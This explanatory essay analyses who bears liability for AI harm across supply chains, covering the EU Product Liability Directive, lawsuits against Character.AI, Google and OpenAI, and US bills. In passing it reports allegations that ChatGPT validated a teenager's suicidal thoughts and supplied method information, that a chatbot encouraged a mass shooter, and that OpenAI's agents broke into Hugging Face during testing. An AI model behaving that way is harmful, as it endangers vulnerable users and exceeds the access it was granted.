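The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Victims can therefore rely on breaches of the AI Act, but its rules for triage tools start only in December 2027. Until then, the patient would need to show a breach of some other rule, perhaps in medical device law. If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

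The directive's disclosure rules cover evidence held by either side in the lawsuit and leave evidence held by anyone else to national law. A patient who sues only the supplier may get the tool's test results but learn nothing about the model. The patient therefore has a reason to sue the chatbot company too, because they could then ask for documents that the AI Act let the company withhold from the supplier.

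### Who pays in the end

If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full €600,000 from either of them, a rule called joint and several liability. Suppose national law assigns 70% of the loss to the supplier and 30% to the chatbot company, but the supplier has only €50,000 left. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would receive €230,000: €50,000 from the supplier and €180,000 from the chatbot company. Under the directive, the patient can recover all €600,000 from the chatbot company. That company can then claim €420,000 from the supplier, a right known as recourse, but it will recover only €50,000 and must bear the shortfall itself.

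No contract can limit what a company owes the patient, and national law can't cap it. The companies can still agree which of them finally bears the loss. To help small software makers, the directive lets a manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree not to seek recourse from them. The software maker must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large company can't usually qualify through a small subsidiary.

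If a five-person firm wrote the part of the triage tool that turns nurses' notes into a list of symptoms, the waiver would protect it from recourse by the supplier. But the patient could still claim the whole €600,000 from the firm if its software was defective, and the waiver doesn't appear to stop the chatbot company from seeking recourse against it.

Businesses object that strict liability discourages innovation, and the objection is strongest for component suppliers under joint liability. A company that charges a few hundred euros a month for access to a model could have to pay €370,000 beyond its own share because a customer it has never met went bankrupt. It might refuse all medical customers, including careful ones, and patients could lose tools that would have helped them.

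But a company whose component isn't defective owes nothing, and makers of brakes and valves have faced this kind of liability since the 1985 directive. Somebody has to bear a bankrupt supplier's share. The chatbot company can at least ask its customers for proof of insurance, while a patient arriving by ambulance can't ask for it. The comparison with brakes is imperfect because a brake maker knows its part is going into a vehicle, whereas a model provider may have thousands of customers with different uses. But the directive already allows for this by making foreseeable use part of the test for a defect. A general exemption for model providers would also protect those that knew what their customers were doing.

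### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. If a hiring tool rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she must rely on discrimination law, under which liability is already strict, as Hacker and Holweg note. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses.

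Information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old directive, that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot company might argue that its chatbot's advice is only information too. The argument seems weak for a triage tool, which exists to rank patients, but a court could take it more seriously if a general chatbot gave someone bad medical advice.

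The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the triage supplier had used a free model from a volunteer project, the supplier would be liable for the model's defects and the volunteers would not. That is fair to the volunteers, but if the supplier went bankrupt, the patient might get nothing. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require it.

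The directive also doesn't cover a model that its maker has neither put on the market nor put into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about harm that AI agents cause during testing. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can.

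A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. AI companies will probably use this defence often, since their own researchers can't always explain a model's behaviour. But a company can find a failure without being able to explain it, and a test that listed the same symptoms in several orders would have found this one. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

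Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that countries may remove this defence and that Finland will continue to exclude it. It also finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions for complex cases, a change the directive may not allow.

All 27 EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, by Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany and Italy, had draft laws, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law adopts it, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older product law. Courts there must still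 interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The older law also still covers products that were on the market before 9 December, until someone substantially modifies them. This gives the supplier of the triage tool a second reason to launch early and then change the tool as little as possible.

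## How companies pass responsibility on: interviews, contracts and court defences, 2023 to 2026

The supplier of the triage tool and the company behind the chatbot would each have good reason to blame the other. Evidence on whether companies in the AI stack actually do this comes from interviews with engineers, from contracts, and from the defences companies raise in court.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computing was eroding accountability. The abstract of her essay on PhilArchive lists four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. "Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can fairly attribute a failure to one of them. This problem grows when those people work for different companies. California's AB 316 now rules out one way of blaming the computer, the defence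 that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Interviews with engineers

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). The participants included university researchers, open-source contributors and employees of eight companies, some small and some with more than 100,000 staff. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment and referrals.

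Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should prevent it. One who worked far upstream compared his work to making pipe-making equipment, with somebody else turning the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing parts declined full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. He didn't think biased translations were his job either, since "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Closer to the users, a technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers. He also distrusted the Facebook-owned platform his product depended on.

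Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, which means dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. This is a sensible way to write code, but they argue that it also teaches people to treat harm as outside their own part. Growth has a similar effect. The virtual-reality firm had met most of its customers in person, and its technical lead said that this would not scale.

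Some people did take responsibility, often when they could see who would be affected. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client wanted software to track the workers' movements, but her team gave the project so little priority that the client eventually withdrew. Another participant's employer cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns.

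The study is good evidence of attitudes. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts, not making excuses, so legal caution probably doesn't explain his view. But the study can't show how common the attitude is, because it interviewed only 27 volunteers, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. A company may also have considerable legal responsibility even if its engineers feel none.

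### What each company can see

Some of these engineers may have been right that they couldn't see the harm. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of a company's view its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond that. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was trained and the setting in which it will run. The model provider doesn't know every setting, and the deployer, who does know the setting, can't inspect the training.

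A system prompt contains standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's messages. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the AI supply chain can add its own system prompt but can see only its own. Suppose a model provider instructs its model to be agreeable, and the developer of a companion app instructs it never to step out of character. Each instruction might be harmless alone, but together they could produce a character that goes along with a child's harmful ideas, and nobody at either company would have read both instructions.

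*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Only the first is a choice, and Ben Gansky studied a case of it through three years of emails between public planners in Oregon and their AI vendor, obtained under freedom of information law. The planners' demands that the vendor and its technology be transparent and accountable led to conflict. Gansky concludes that trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements are among the limits on what customers can achieve with such demands. The emails concern a single vendor, but they are better evidence of conduct than interviews because they were not written for a researcher.

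Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while avoiding responsibility. In the 1990s, software vendors sold discs under licences that kept ownership with the vendor and denied liability even for harm from defects. A company that offers its model through an API can keep more control than those vendors, because it can change the service, withdraw it or cut off a customer at any time. Its terms may still disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use the model.

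Cobbe and colleagues' best example comes from data protection law. European law places most duties on the "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which only follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services and are probably controllers. The EU's highest court looks at what a company does, whatever its contract says, but the contract's description stands until somebody brings a case or starts an investigation.

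The same article criticised the draft AI Act for holding a downstream company responsible for training and testing it had never controlled. It argued that this could end up "effectively shielding" the upstream company from liability. The final Act addressed part of this criticism by giving model providers their own duties.

Later work has mostly extended the diagnosis. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the causes of AI unaccountability into nine categories, including gaps between organisations, and presents each as making accountability impossible. That claim is too strong. The 2025 paper mentions that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe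 Biden's voice, even though several parties were involved in the calls.

### What a contract can move

Contracts are more direct evidence than interviews because a company's lawyers word them to determine who bears a loss. They do this mainly through four kinds of clause. Suppose the developer of the companion chatbot has accepted a model provider's standard terms, and the twelve-year-old is harmed.

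| Clause | Effect between provider and developer | Effect on the child's claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, which forbids certain uses | The provider can suspend a developer who breaks it | Doesn't bar the claim, but helps the provider argue that the developer caused the harm |
| Disclaimer, which promises nothing about the output | The developer can't easily complain that the model was unsuitable | None |
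| Liability cap | Limits what the developer can recover from the provider | None |
| Indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses | The developer repays what the provider has to pay others | None, though it affects who finally pays |

The last column follows from the rule that a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The child promised the model provider nothing, so the provider can't reduce her rights by getting somebody else's agreement. She may have tapped "accept" on the developer's own terms when she installed the app, but the law generally lets children get out of such contracts.

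Model providers and their business customers can indemnify each other. In late 2023 the providers OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. OpenAI's business terms at the time also required customers to cover outsiders' claims about the applications they built, and Anthropic's required them to cover claims arising from uses that broke its rules. Under such terms, the provider pays if a novelist sues over copied text, but it can try to recover its costs from the developer if a child is hurt by a companion app.

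Like the right of recourse in European law, an indemnity protects a provider only to the extent that the company that owes the money can pay. The provider is therefore much better protected against the mistakes of a bank that has built a chatbot on its model than against those of a small developer with few assets.

A liability cap can hurt the family even though it doesn't bind them. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited the company's liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater. Suppose a similar cap limits the developer's claims against the provider, and the developer has paid the provider $3,000 in the past year. If the family sues only the developer, and the model is mainly at fault, the developer can recover no more than $3,000 from the provider to help pay them. To get more from the provider, the family would have to sue it directly,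 and they can't do that without knowing who it is.

People who use a chatbot under its provider's terms have agreed to the disclaimer, so they are in a weaker position than people who haven't. But for physical injuries, American product liability law generally disregards disclaimers by the seller of a new product. Companies argue that a chatbot isn't a product, and a court's view on this can affect whether the disclaimer protects them.

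Terms of service show how a company wants losses to be divided, but they are poor evidence of what a court will enforce or whether the company polices its own rules. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear after a watchdog group published its findings, though OpenAI's policies had applied to the maker before then.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the best-known American case, Google, the upstream company, denied that it was part of the supply chain. In April 2023, at age 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. He became intensely attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

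Garcia's case against Google depended on its history with Character Technologies and the company's two founders. According to the allegations set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the founders developed a language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November and started Character Technologies. In 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, and received a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model, and rehired both founders.

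The defendants shared two main arguments, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. Character Technologies and Google had a practical reason not to blame each other. A defendant that proves the other was at fault helps the plaintiff, and companies that do business together can divide the costs between themselves later. Court filings may therefore understate how much suppliers disagree about who should pay.

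Garcia argued that Google was a component-part manufacturer. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

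Judge Anne Conway ruled on Google's motion to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Conway accepted that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this to an earlier case in which a brand-name drug company's label did not become a component when generic drug makers copied it. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

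Chips and cloud services are general-purpose inputs, and it seems odd to count renting them out as taking part in a chatbot's design. Conway herself cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car. Her reasoning is stronger where it relies on the allegation that the model itself came from Google. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the relationship between the companies complex. Google employed Character AI's founders both before and after the product was built, and few model providers have that history with a customer.

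An ordinary model provider is in one respect easier to sue than Google was, because a company that rents its model to a companion app can't deny that it supplied a component. The dispute is then about whether the model was defective. The provider will blame the character the developer wrote, much as the chatbot company could blame the triage tool's design under the European directive. That defence fails if the model encourages self-harm whatever character it is given.

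Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Garcia pointed to internal reports in which Google's researchers described the dangers of its models, including the risk that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway found that these reports could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. She also distinguished Google's help from the publicly available services in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

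The reliance on internal research is troubling because a company that had never studied the dangers would have been harder to accuse of knowing about them. Arlen raises the same objection, that liability can discourage firms from looking. Most model providers could also answer the claim by saying that they offer all their customers the same API on the same terms.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google disagreed with the decision. Its spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) that Google and Character.AI are "entirely separate" and that Google had no part in creating, designing or managing the app.

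No court tested that statement against the evidence. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to ABC17 News, the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

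The settlement doesn't establish that Google was liable, because companies also settle claims they expect to win. The May 2025 ruling shows only that Google didn't get out of the case at the start, when doing so costs a defendant least, by arguing that another company made the app. Another trial court may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but doesn't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so when Adam Raine's parents sued the company, there was no separate app developer to blame. Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and later talked to it about suicide. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

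In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed Raine's death, at least in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reports. It argued that he had broken its terms by seeking advice about self-harm, and cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. PC Gamer found it hard to believe that a company would base any part of such a defence on a breach of its terms of service.

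Defendants routinely list every defence they might want later, because they can lose any they leave out. OpenAI's string of near-synonyms is typical of such lists. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also denied causing Adam Raine's death. OpenAI stressed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a further passage, about messages in which Raine described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted.

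The causation argument is serious. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury could find that a boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have died whatever the chatbot had written. The 100 referrals show that OpenAI had built a precaution that worked at least some of the time. But they may also help the boy's parents, because a jury may wonder why the conversations were able to continue if the system detected the danger that often.

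The misuse argument is weaker. American product law generally expects a manufacturer to guard against misuse it can foresee, and a company's rule against discussing self-harm is evidence that it foresaw some users would try. Raine was also a minor, which makes it harder to hold him to the terms. Even if the contract doesn't matter, his conduct could still affect his parents' claim, because when a family sues over a death, courts in many states reduce the damages if the person who died was partly at fault.

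The misuse argument also moves responsibility onto the user, which *No One to Blame* lists among its conditions of unaccountability. A teenager is an especially poor choice to hold responsible, since he knows less about the model than anyone else involved and has the least power to change it.

By late 2026 it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a group of families testing this in a San Francisco courtroom.

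### Plaintiffs who never agreed to the terms

Defences based on a user's conduct are less useful when the injured person wasn't the user. In a Florida federal case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI is asking the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

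State governments haven't agreed to the terms either, so a user's promise not to misuse the product can't bind the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026. The number of states makes their unproven accusations look better supported than they are. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and that long passages are identical.

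OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is potentially much stronger than the one about terms of service. American courts seldom require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, such as a therapist's with a patient. The woman would have to persuade the court either that a chatbot provider has such a relationship with its users, or that ChatGPT's replies were themselves a careless act that made the shooting more likely. If the court finds that OpenAI owed her no duty, her negligence claim fails, even if the company could easily have prevented the shooting.

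## US bills on model providers and deployers, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, American legislators wrote bills to settle who owes which duties, instead of leaving the question to the courts. Some put duties on the company that trains a model, and others on the businesses that use it. Two bills would have given model providers immunity if they published documents about their models. Several bills define "developer" broadly enough to include companies further down the chain.

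### California's duties for model providers

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. A developer had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and take reasonable care that the model didn't cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

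The bill also made the developer responsible for most modified copies of its model. Another company took over responsibility for a copy only if it trained the copy further using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. The bill voided contract terms, including terms of service, that shifted the developer's liability to customers in exchange for access.

Critics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse. The objection is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Stripping out a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have kept responsibility for nearly every dangerous copy and couldn't have recalled any of them. Supporters could rightly reply that the developer chose to release the model, and that a duty of reasonable care doesn't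 make it liable for every misuse. But for a sufficiently capable open model, reasonable care might have meant not releasing it at all, and the bill left that decision to the courts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. This is a good reason to give deployers duties as well, but it does less to justify exempting providers, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no hospital or bank uses it.

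California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that publishes a plan, follows it and reports honestly has met its duties under SB 53, even if its model later contributes to a disaster.

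But SB 53 gives the developer no immunity in return. Victims could still sue for negligence, and the developer's published plan might help them by showing which precautions it knew about. If the developer skipped one, it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have thought of that precaution.

### Colorado's duties for both layers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Developers and deployers each had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, but the developer's duty covered only the uses it had intended and contracted for.

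A company that met the law's specific requirements received a "rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care. This safe harbour was narrow. It applied only when the attorney general sued to enforce the law, and the attorney general could still try to prove carelessness. A rejected job applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law wouldn't face the presumption.

The law let a deployer with fewer than 50 employees skip its own impact assessment if it used the system as the developer intended, didn't train it on its own data, and passed on any assessment the developer had supplied. This spared a ten-person letting agency, for example, a task it probably couldn't do well, but it might also mean nobody checked how the system treated the people who applied to that agency.

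Lowenstein Sandler reports that the law's start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and that the law drew a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the law.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duties | Reasonable care; documents for deployers; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Documents for deployers; notice of important updates |
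| Deployer's main duties | Reasonable care; risk management programme; yearly impact assessment; notice and appeal | Notice; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Effect of compliance | Presumption of reasonable care in the attorney general's cases | No defence to breaking another law |
| New right for individuals to sue | None | None |

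The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 law remains law until then, so its duties have formally applied since 30 June 2026.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties. Until 2030, the office must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

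When a victim sues under existing discrimination law, the law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer "based on their relative fault". A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Suppose a vendor sells software for ranking job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose whom to lay off. If the rankings discriminate against older workers, the employer is liable, but the vendor probably isn't.

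This rule is fair to a vendor that knew nothing about the layoffs. But it depends on how the vendor presented and set up its product, so a vendor that knew about them and did nothing might also escape liability. The shield's limits are uncertain because another subsection preserves any liability "separate and apart" from this section, and a laid-off worker could argue that this allows an ordinary claim against the vendor.

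Some companies are also exempt from the definition of developer. A company no longer counts as one if an unaffiliated business changes the intended use of the company's system, and a component maker doesn't count if someone builds its component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A general chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. Like Article 25 of the EU AI Act, these rules give a model provider an incentive to write a prohibition, and the actual-knowledge rule also gives it an incentive not to find out what its customers do.

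Colorado is much stricter on contracts. Suppose a court awards an applicant $500,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor. Under a typical indemnity clause, the vendor could make the employer reimburse its $300,000 share. Colorado voids such clauses where they cover a company's own part in the discrimination. A vendor that supplied the required documents can still be indemnified for uses it never intended, and either company can buy insurance. An employer with little bargaining power therefore no longer has to pay for its vendor's mistakes.

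### Immunity in return for documents

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers when a licensed professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. A developer that qualifies "shall be immune from civil liability for errors". To qualify, it must publish:

- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations
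- the model specification, which includes the system prompt and any guiding document used in training.

The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. It can black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each redaction. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, but it would override state-law claims.

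Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, denies that it creates blanket immunity. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill would set predictable standards under which professionals are "ultimately responsible" for their advice.

A good argument for shielding developers from liability is that a doctor knows the patient and can reject a bad recommendation, while a developer that fears lawsuits in 50 states might refuse to sell to doctors at all. Under a similar rule in American drug law, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. The bill would also make developers publish system prompts, which would help professionals decide when to trust a product.

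The drug rule covers only warnings, but the RISE Act would also excuse careless design. Its definition of "error" includes misleading output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". A developer would still have immunity if it carelessly failed to prevent such an error, even if it could have done so easily.

The professional may not be liable either. Suppose an AI tool recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a patient suffers losses of $3 million, and the doctor has $1 million of insurance and few other assets. If the doctor was careless, the patient might collect $1 million. If any competent doctor would have missed the mistake, the doctor wasn't negligent and the patient gets nothing. Without the bill, the patient could try to recover the full $3 million from a careless developer. So the patient is worst off when the tool makes an error that no doctor could catch, which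 is also when the developer's care matters most.

The bill's definition of a developer widens this gap because it includes anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, or sells one under their own name. If a software company builds the dosing tool on a rented model, both the company and the model provider could claim immunity, provided each met the conditions.

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important failure. If it learned on 1 March that its tool confuses two drugs, it could wait until 31 March to tell doctors without losing immunity, unless the delay was reckless. Requiring developers to warn doctors immediately about dangerous failures would improve the bill considerably.

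The RISE Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Illinois considered a similar exchange for disasters in SB 3444, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer of the most advanced models "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by criminal conduct of a model acting without meaningful human intervention. In return, the developer must publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until it releases the model.

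The bill lists the topics that the protocol must cover, including testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The protocol must also describe how the developer will monitor for harm after release, but the developer can keep its immunity without doing that monitoring, because the condition covers only what it does before release. Deliberately ignoring an obvious danger might still count as recklessness and end the immunity, but ordinary carelessness would not.

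The Illinois bill treats compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework as compliance with its own. California's SB 53, which the largest developers have to follow, is an obvious candidate. Illinois might then shield those developers from its residents' claims in return for documents that California already requires.

The case for the bill is that a single catastrophe could produce more claims than a developer can predict or insure, and that clear conditions at least reward companies for publishing their safety plans. But bankruptcy already limits a company's losses, which weakens its reason to take care, as Shavell showed. Immunity would weaken that reason further by removing liability even for damages the company could pay. A terrorist who used a model to build a weapon probably couldn't afford to compensate the victims, and if the model acted alone, there might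 be no other wrongdoer to sue.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. SB 3261 would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Committee on Assignments on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

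### Laws meant to remove excuses

California's AB 316 also addresses harm that an AI system causes on its own, but it takes the opposite approach. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The rule covers model providers, app developers and deployers. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

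The law removes one argument and creates no new claim. The injured person must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for liability. The law expressly leaves defendants free to offer evidence about three matters:

- Causation. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam Raine's death would still be available.
- Foreseeability. A company can still argue that it couldn't reasonably have expected what happened.
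- Comparative fault. A model provider can still blame the app developer, and the app developer can blame the provider or the user.

Foreseeability will probably cause the most disputes. Under AB 316, defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they may still be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and lawyers can easily recast the first argument as the second. Courts will have to decide whether liability requires that the company could have foreseen the exact behaviour or only the general kind of harm. If they require the exact behaviour, AB 316 will achieve very little, because developers can seldom predict a model's precise output.

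California's federation of labor unions supported the bill, while the state's chamber of commerce and TechNet, an industry group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence would remain available, according to the California Legislature. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the result as narrow but targeted.

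The comparative fault provision can determine how much an injured family receives. In California negligence cases, each defendant can owe all of the economic loss, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for suffering. If a jury awards a family $1 million for treatment and $2 million for suffering, and assigns 70% of the fault to a bankrupt app developer and 30% to the model provider, the provider owes $1 million for treatment plus $600,000 for suffering. The family never receives the remaining $1.4 million. California courts have treated suppliers of one defective product more strictly, making each liable for the whole loss. The family could recover the remaining $1.4 million from the provider if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product.

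The *AI LEAD Act*, introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Injured people could sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. Compliance with a safety statute would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't bar the claim. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin argues that letting victims sue will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

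Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the system, or if it makes a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, design or use and that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The original developer avoids strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by such a modification, so it can still be held liable if a weakness in the unmodified model contributed.

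Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is in court and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer. This rule is a sensible answer to Shavell's problem of the defendant who can't pay, because it gives a deployer such as a hospital a reason to choose a developer with assets or insurance.

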